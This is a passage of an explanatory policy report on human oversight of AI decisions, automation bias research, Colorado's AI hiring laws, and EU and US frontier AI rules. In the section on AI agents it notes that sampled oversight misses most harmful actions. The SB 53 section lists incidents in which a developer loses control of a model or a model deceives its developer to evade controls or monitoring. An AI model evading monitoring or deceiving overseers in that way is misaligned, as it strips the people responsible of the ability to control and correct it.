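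The participants were not choosing real colleagues, and because the candidates were equally good, they had little to lose by using the AI as a tie-breaker. The candidates' equal quality also makes the result worrying, because every choice was defensible on its own and someone who saw one batch of CVs had no good way of telling that the AI was choosing by race. A recruiter who approves one shortlist at a time has the same problem.

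Disagreeing with a machine also takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. An employer that requires a written reason for overriding its AI screening tool, but not for agreeing with it, should therefore expect fewer overrides, regardless of how accurate the tool is.

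Wrong suggestions from AI can also mislead doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With a correct suggestion, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. With a wrong one, accuracy fell to 20% for the least experienced and 45% for the most experienced. A product that was wrong that often might not stay in use for long, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to a bad suggestion than of how often patients suffer from one.

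Training does not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for some of the physicians, who scored significantly worse than the others. If doctors are this vulnerable after 20 hours of training, a duty to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias will probably achieve little by itself.

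Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI access to ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, calculated from three other language models' ratings. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a wide margin of uncertainty (1.4 to 13.9 points). Because the signal relied on other AI models, it could fail whenever they missed the same error.

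*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Thirteen studies is a small sample, and the radiologists were experts too, but experiments on online workers probably exaggerate how easily professionals defer to a machine.

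### Trusting it selectively

People can also ignore a machine that is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when they received a risk-assessment tool, but gradually returned to their old habits.

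Both errors appear in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 Italians and Germans do timed sums and play a game that showed how much of a loan they would repay. Then, in the summer of 2023, a group of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen candidates had done.

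About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned the last group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not help. Participants followed the generic, discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Participants who decided without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women among those who used the generic AI. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

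But the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one candidate much higher, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They also describe selective reliance, in which people follow advice that suits their existing preferences and override the rest. The AI's bias still affected the outcomes, because a slight influence in the same direction on every decision is enough to disadvantage a group.

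The stakes were only a few euros, and real recruiters know more about candidates than six facts and a grade. But in follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals gave reasons to expect similar behaviour at work. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) is part of the Commission, which proposed the human oversight rule in Article 14. It concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

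### How good must the reviewer be?

A reviewer can miss the system's errors and can also introduce new ones. Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the 950 correct decisions. On average:

errors after review = (50 × 0.70) + (950 × 0.05) = 35 + 47.5 = 82.5

So errors rise from 50 to about 82, even though the reviewer leaves 95% of the good decisions alone. There are so many more correct decisions than wrong ones that a small rate of mistaken overrides outweighs a much larger rate of successful ones. Review reduces errors only if:

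share of errors corrected ÷ share of correct decisions overturned > correct decisions ÷ errors

The system makes 950 correct decisions and 50 errors, so a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if the share of errors they catch is more than 19 times the share of correct decisions they wrongly overturn. A reviewer who wrongly overturns 5% of correct decisions would have to catch more than 95% of the errors, and one who catches 30% of the errors can wrongly overturn no more than about 1.6% of correct decisions. This is the same as requiring more than half of all overrides to be right. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of correct decisions is right in only 15 of about 62 overrides. A reviewer who ignores the system and judges every case afresh must be more accurate than the system, which is right 95% of the time.

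Oversight therefore helps most when the system makes many errors. If the system had made 200 errors, the same reviewer would have corrected 60 and added 40 new ones. As systems improve, it becomes harder for a human to improve on their decisions, and human review that reduced errors when an agency bought its software may increase them after an upgrade.

Human review is more likely to help on appeal, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. If 100 claimants appeal and the system was wrong about 40 of them, the same reviewer would correct 12 errors and make three new ones. This is a modest improvement, whereas having the reviewer check all 1,000 claims made the results worse.

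The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose the original 50 errors were all wrongful refusals, the reviewer's own mistakes were all undeserved payments, and a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as an undeserved payment. Correcting 15 refusals would then prevent more harm than 47.5 undeserved payments would cause, so the review would be worthwhile despite the higher error count. An agency has to decide which errors matter most before it can tell whether human review helps.

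### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks governments have relied on human oversight without checking that it works. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule an algorithm, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they judge an algorithm's advice poorly and often override it in the wrong cases.

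His more original argument is that such rules can do harm even when everybody obeys them. The promise of a human check makes a flawed tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing, even though the tool's maker kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges would still use their own discretion. Oversight can also shift blame from the people who chose a tool to the person overseeing it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man following a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. That criticism may have been fair, but it drew attention away from the decision to use the software.

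Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A benefits office might gather the evidence by having some officials decide past claims with the tool and others without it, much as the Joint Research Centre did with recruiters and bankers.

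One objection to this proposal is that it holds software to a standard that officials working alone have never had to meet. Trials also cost money, and officials may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. These are reasons to keep the trials simple, but they don't justify skipping them, because a council that is about to score thousands of people should be able to afford to test a few hundred old cases first. The proposal fits private employers less well because they have no equivalent of democratic approval, though a regulator could still ask them for the same evidence.

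### What averages leave out

Green's critics can reply that accuracy is not the only purpose of review. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside the absence of bias. Someone who loses her benefits may reasonably want a person to hear her explanation and answer for the outcome, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. On this view, it is disrespectful to decide a case without any person considering it, even if the decision is correct.

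Human review can also catch unusual cases. Screening software might mark down a nurse for a two-year gap in her CV because it did not recognise the title of a nursing job she held abroad. A recruiter could find this out with a short phone call. Such cases may be too rare to change the average much, but they matter a great deal to the people affected. Green acknowledges that human discretion sometimes works. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child abuse were less likely to follow a risk tool when a technical fault had made it display the wrong score.

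These arguments are good for some kinds of review but weak for others. A recruiter who approves 370 rejections in an afternoon has not listened to any of the applicants, so it is hard to see how this review respects their dignity. An appeal in which an applicant can add facts and the reviewer can change the result does much more for her. Similarly, the Allegheny staff had information about the family that the tool's score did not reflect.

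Discretion also allows prejudice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study believed they were better than an AI at judging a candidate's particular situation, but they partly used their freedom to favour the kinds of people they preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest basing overrides on things that only a human can judge, and reviewing the overrides for bias. An employer could ask its recruiters to record any relevant information that the software lacked. A reviewer could then check a specific reason such as "she was abroad", which isn't possible with "not a good fit".

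### When AI acts by itself

All these experiments involve a system that gives an answer for someone to act on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of oversight were designed for this kind of system. An AI agent instead carries out a task through a long series of its own actions, such as sending messages, editing files or buying things.

Discussing Gmail's spam protection, Green noted that people who oversee automated decisions have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Agents make this worse. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, supervising that agent takes five people, which defeats the purpose of having it. If one person checks a random 2% of the actions instead, any single harmful action has a 98% chance of going unseen.

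Speed matters as much as volume because a stop button is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time. In several incidents in 2026, companies found out only afterwards what their agents had done. Each step an agent takes can also look harmless when the sequence is harmful, just as each shortlist in the hiring experiment looked reasonable.

Companies can require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments or deleting records. They can also have other software watch the agent and refer suspicious actions to a person. If the software does this well, the reviewer gets a small set of cases with a high share of real problems, as with appeals. But if it misses a harmful action, the reviewer never sees it. Limits on what an agent can access or spend are more dependable in this respect, because they work even when nobody is paying attention.

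## How do the three strategies compare on the same decision?

Colorado has passed two laws covering the same kinds of decisions. The first, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which relies on transparency and human review. Applying both laws to one rejected job applicant shows what each strategy would do for her. The comparison is hypothetical because neither law has been enforced. The first never took effect, and the second takes effect on 1 January 2027.

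### The 2024 law

SB 24-205 covered high-risk systems, defined as AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person's access to something important, such as a job, a loan, housing, education or health care. This trigger resembles the EU's, but the main duty came from discrimination law. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which meant unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected trait. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, calls SB 24-205 the first comprehensive state AI law to impose such a duty.

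In accident law, courts have had generations to work out what reasonable care means for a driver or shopkeeper. They had no such body of decisions on hiring software, so the Act specified some of what reasonable care required. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme, with a written policy for finding and reducing the risk of discrimination. It also had to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data, how the deployer measured its performance, and any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination.

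A company that did all this was presumed to have used reasonable care, although the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. A deployer that discovered its system had caused discrimination had to tell the attorney general within 90 days. Employers with fewer than 50 staff could avoid most of the paperwork.

The 2024 law also contained transparency and oversight rules. Applicants would have received a notice, the reasons for a rejection, a chance to correct their data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a person. SB 26-189 keeps versions of the notice, the data correction and the appeal, but requires only a description of the decision and the software's part in it instead of the reasons. In 2026 Colorado therefore kept forms of transparency and oversight but removed the discrimination rules, which were the preventive part of the 2024 law.

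### Why Colorado gave it up

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law while asking legislators to improve it. He worried about the burden on companies and objected that the law regulated the results of AI regardless of intent. Legislators later postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, was also sceptical of it. A state working group then drew up a replacement, which Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes. The final statute kept the group's proposals for three-year record-keeping and notices adapted to each field.

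On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block Colorado's 2024 law. It brought six constitutional claims, including free speech and equal protection. Its central argument, as summarised in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), is that the discrimination rules would force developers to change their models' output to suit the state's preferred views. xAI also attacked an exemption for discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*), arguing that Colorado had written discrimination into the law.

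The US government joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. It argued that a deployer who must monitor outcomes and answer for disparities will adjust its system until they disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Critics of disparate-impact law similarly object that it pushes employers towards quotas. The argument is partly persuasive, because "reasonable care" doesn't tell employers clearly when they have done enough, and a nervous employer may see equal outcomes across groups as the safe choice. But the law covered only unlawful disparities. No court has ruled on either side's argument.

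### What the replacement requires

According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the new bill on 1 May. The House passed it by 57 votes to six, the Senate approved the final version by 34 to one, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated decision-making technology and does not use the term "high-risk". This technology is software that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone decide about an individual. The duties apply when it "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the choice.

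Colorado's trigger is wider than those in New York City and California. New York City's Local Law 144 does not apply if an employer gives the score no more weight than other criteria. California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) adds in *A view from DC* that California exempts many smaller businesses, while Colorado has no size threshold. But where California's rules apply, they can give people a right to opt out of the automated process, which Colorado's law does not.

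A developer must give deployers documentation of the tool's intended uses, training data, known limitations and proper human review. The deployer must tell people that it uses the tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it. The deployer must also explain how to find out the tool's name, its developer and the sources of the data.

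The person can then correct factual errors in the data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and the definition has four further parts:

- The reviewer considers the relevant primary evidence that is available.
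- The reviewer has training for the task.
- The reviewer does not default to the system's output.
- The reviewer has enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, kinds of input and main factors.

The third part is aimed at automation bias. It is the hardest to check because a reviewer who agrees with the software out of habit gives the same answer as one who agrees after careful thought.

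Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation can be fixed, the company gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can act, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This provision expires in 2030. People cannot sue an employer for failing to send them an explanation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the Act would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. One person working two days a week could investigate only a few of the state's employers, landlords and lenders.

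Discrimination by software remains illegal in Colorado under older laws, and complying with SB 26-189 is no defence. The new statute requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer. If a court found an employer 60% responsible and the tool's developer 40%, each would normally owe its own share. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, which a vendor with strong bargaining power could otherwise do. This gives both companies a reason to care about bias if they think someone might prove it.

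### The rules and the court's stay

Unlike the 2024 law, the statute does not require the employer to give the reasons for a rejection. It left the details of the explanation to the attorney general. The first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore that requirement. A deployer would have to name the principal reasons specifically, so a reference to "internal standards" would not be enough. If a score was among the reasons, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the data behind it.

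The August draft also set strict rules for human review. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or anyone who worked under that person. The reviewer could not use automated decision-making technology in the review and had to justify the result in writing. A deployer that refused a review as commercially unreasonable had to prove that it was unreasonable, with specific evidence about matters such as cost, the deployer's size and the harm to the person.

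Businesses thought a revised draft in October still went too far. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to a presumption that a tool had influenced any decision consistent with its output. A reviewer who independently agreed with the software would look the same as one who had copied it. That is true, but only the employer knows which happened, so it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, pressed for stronger rules.

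*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. The rules presume that a score or ranking influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. An employer can rebut this by showing what else the recruiter looked at, how much time the recruiter had, and whether the recruiter had authority to disagree. In Colorado, unlike New York, an employer that says its software didn't influence a decision must be ready to prove it.

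Enforcement might not begin in January. On 27 April the court hearing xAI's case approved a stay that both sides had requested. It bars the attorney general from penalising or investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, including SB 26-189. Jenner & Block describes the agreement as protecting xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to one company.

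xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make its request, which gives it until 17 December if the period runs from 19 November. It may need to rewrite its case, because the duty it attacked no longer exists. Meanwhile, the stay does more than postpone enforcement. An employer that sends no explanations in January could escape a state penalty for that month permanently if the court has not ruled by then. The attorney general has also said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", in a letter that Crenshaw quotes.

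### One applicant under both laws

An employer in Denver uses the recruitment screener from earlier sections, and its recruiter reads the 30 highest-scoring CVs out of 400. One of the 370 rejected applicants is a woman who took two years off to look after a child. Her score was lower partly because of an individual error, in which the screener misread a date and recorded a four-year break. The screener also lowered her score by deducting points for having a career break at all, a rule that disadvantages women as a group compared with men.

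Under the 2024 law, the employer would have had to look for the deduction's effect whether or not she complained. A competent impact assessment would compare men's and women's pass rates, find the gap and trace it to career breaks. The screener's maker also owed reasonable care, so it should have tested for this before selling the product. If the employer concluded that the screener had discriminated, the employer would have had to report this to the attorney general.

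She would probably never have heard about any of it, since the assessments were not public. The law also relied heavily on the employer's honesty, because it did not prescribe a statistical test and employers had to report any discrimination they found. So a cautious company might have preferred a long assessment with few numbers in it. Her remedy would have been the explanation and appeal, which could have corrected the date. Like the 2026 law, SB 24-205 gave her no right to sue under it.

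Under the replacement, she first sees a notice on the employer's careers page that software helps select candidates. She applies, and receives a letter within 30 days of her rejection. If the letter follows the August draft, it says that software scored her CV at 48 out of 100 and that the main reason was a gap in her employment. She asks for her data, sees the wrong date and has the employer correct it. She can also ask for human review.

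The draft gave the employer 45 days to complete a review. If the applicant took five days to reply to a letter that arrived on day 30, the result could come on day 80, by which time somebody else may well have the job. The draft asked deployers to suspend a decision during a review "where possible", but few employers will leave a post empty for that long. The employer might also refuse the review as commercially unreasonable. If a tenth of the 370 rejected applicants asked for a review and each took half an hour, the reviews would take about 18 hours in total. A large employer would struggle to call that unreasonable, though a small charity might have a better case.

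If the review succeeds and she gets an interview, the deduction for career breaks still remains. The reviewer had to examine her case but didn't have to compare her with other applicants. SB 26-189 requires the employer to keep records showing that it followed the law, but it doesn't require the employer to calculate pass rates by sex or the developer to test for bias. The attorney general could investigate, but would first need a reason to suspect this employer, and an applicant who got her interview is unlikely to provide one.

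The letter does give her written confirmation that software influenced her rejection, which Workday says most of the people who joined the case against it lack. She could also find out who made the software. If 50 women received letters that gave career breaks as the reason, a lawyer could identify the specific practice that a disparate-impact claim has to challenge. But the women would need to find each other first, and they would still lack the men's results. The pattern might be discovered this way years later, whereas the 2024 law made somebody responsible for looking every year.

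### Which strategies cover each other's gaps?

The table compares the strategies as they would work on a decision like hers.

| | Discrimination duties | Transparency | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before use if the law requires testing, otherwise after the harm | Before the decision (notice) and after it (explanation) | During the decision or on appeal |
| Who bears the work | Companies that must test, or victims who must sue | The employer, then the applicant who has to act on it | The reviewer, and on appeal the applicant too |
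| Evidence it produces | Pass rates by group, assessments, court records | One person's reasons, score and data | A record of why one decision stood or changed |
| How it typically fails | Nobody tests, or victims can't get proof | People can't use what they learn | The reviewer defers to the software or overrides it wrongly |
| What it detects | Group harm, rarely an individual error | Individual error, and group harm only if companies publish totals | Mostly individual error |

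Explanations and human review work well together. An explanation is of little use if nobody will reconsider the decision, and a reviewer can do more with a specific complaint than with a bare request to look again. Colorado kept these two strategies, but they are the pair least able to make up for each other's main weakness, because both examine one person at a time. If 37 of the 370 rejected applicants asked for a review and five of them got interviews, the deduction would still have lowered the scores of women who never appealed, and it would do the same for the next vacancy.

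Explanations combine better with discrimination law. People learn from them that they may have a claim, and a lawsuit can then impose the consequences that disclosure lacks. Fault-sharing also helps, because a vendor cannot leave all the liability to its customers. This combination still lacks early statistical evidence, which only a duty to test provides before someone is harmed.

Testing alone would not be enough either. If the screener misread a date in one of every 50 CVs, for men and women alike, it could select both at the same rate and pass the four-fifths rule while rejecting good candidates by mistake. Only someone who knows the right date, such as the candidate, can catch the error, and she needs an explanation to learn of it and a reviewer to correct it. The best combination is therefore a duty to test for group harm, with explanations and appeals for individual mistakes.

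Colorado could add a testing requirement without restoring the old duty of care, by having larger deployers calculate pass rates by sex, race and age once a year and keep the results with the records they must already hold for three years. The attorney general could then ask for the figures without having to prove anything first. Employers would object that they were collecting evidence against themselves, and some would still be tempted to adjust their numbers, though less than under a fixed minimum ratio. Small employers have too few applicants for the figures to mean much, so the screener's maker, which can combine results from all its customers, would have to do the testing for them.

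## How do laws aimed at the most capable systems work?

Laws aimed at the most capable systems address dangers such as a frontier model helping somebody make a biological weapon. Comparing men's and women's pass rates can show whether a hiring tool built on that model discriminates, but it can't reveal this danger. The laws therefore apply to the model and the company that trains it, whatever customers later do with it. The EU has such rules in the AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have each passed their own laws. All of these laws cover models based mainly on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model.

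### Estimating training compute

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, or weights. During training, the model processes text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the training software adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So:

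training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP

That is just above the threshold in the three state laws and about ten times the EU's. A developer can also estimate the total from its hardware. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed on average, would reach this total in nearly five months.

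Many recent models are sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the American and European thresholds.

The state laws also count the computation used in later stages of training, such as fine-tuning on specialised material and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the first stage and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone.

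Few companies publish how much computation they use to train their models, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026 Epoch listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 therefore covers several times as many models as a threshold of 10^26, though people dispute whether either threshold identifies the dangerous models.

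### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two levels. The lower level starts at about 10^23 FLOP. Developers at that level must document their models, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training material and give information to companies that build on the model. The last duty would help the firm that makes the recruitment screener.

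The upper level is for models with "systemic risk", meaning a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or number of users.

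Developers at the upper level must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Act contains little detail on how to do this. The details are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. That July, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

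A company that signs the safety chapter decides in advance how much systemic risk it will accept and commits not to release a model that exceeds that level. It must also bring in outside evaluators unless, according to CSIS, the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. Companies complained that this went beyond the Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

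The Code covers a wider range of harm than any of the state laws, including large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. Its deadlines for reporting an incident depend on what happened:

- two days if critical infrastructure stops working properly on a serious scale
- five days if the company suffers a serious breach of its cybersecurity
- ten days if somebody dies
- 15 days if the incident harms people's health or fundamental rights, or damages property or the environment

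These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

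California nearly adopted a much stricter law, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modifications of them. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. People who spoke to CSIS said that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

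Newsom objected, among other things, that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they prioritized transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. SB 53 put those recommendations into law in September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier safety law in the United States.

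The experts summarised their approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design their own precautions, because they know the technology best, and then checks whether they did what they said. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it generates the evidence legislators need to write better rules later. The group is close to its subject, as one member has since joined the California office that receives the companies' reports and another now works at Anthropic.

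### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in revenue.

Those duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of one of the listed kinds. Help with a weapon of mass destruction counts only if it is expert-level, and crimes that a model might commit without meaningful human oversight count only if they are cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft. The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Losses from separate incidents are not combined, so if criminals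 used a model for a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each, the thefts would not meet the threshold even though the losses would total $2 billion.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which is its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the weights from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. This matters because a company may use its strongest model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

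All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
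- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under this list, a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

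The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. These employees can tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger, or about a breach of the law. If an employee is dismissed and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it and inform directors every quarter. Other employees are protected only by the state's general whistleblower law.

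The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, whereas the EU could fine it up to $300 million. The penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model on investors' money and had hardly any revenue would be legally required to report a critical incident, but would face no fine under this clause for failing to do so.

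### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025 than in its final form. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final version, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates to 27 March 2026, replaced the original text and is modelled on California's law.

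Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. All three laws use the same compute and revenue tests and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table shows how they differ.

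| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
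| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fees | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The most important difference in New York may be who runs the law. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers pay for a dedicated office that can write rules, including new reporting requirements. California's emergency office has no such general power. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions, once a year, and the legislature then has to act. New York can therefore tighten its law much faster, if the office has the staff and the will. New York also requires a framework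 to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, a phrase missing from the other two laws.

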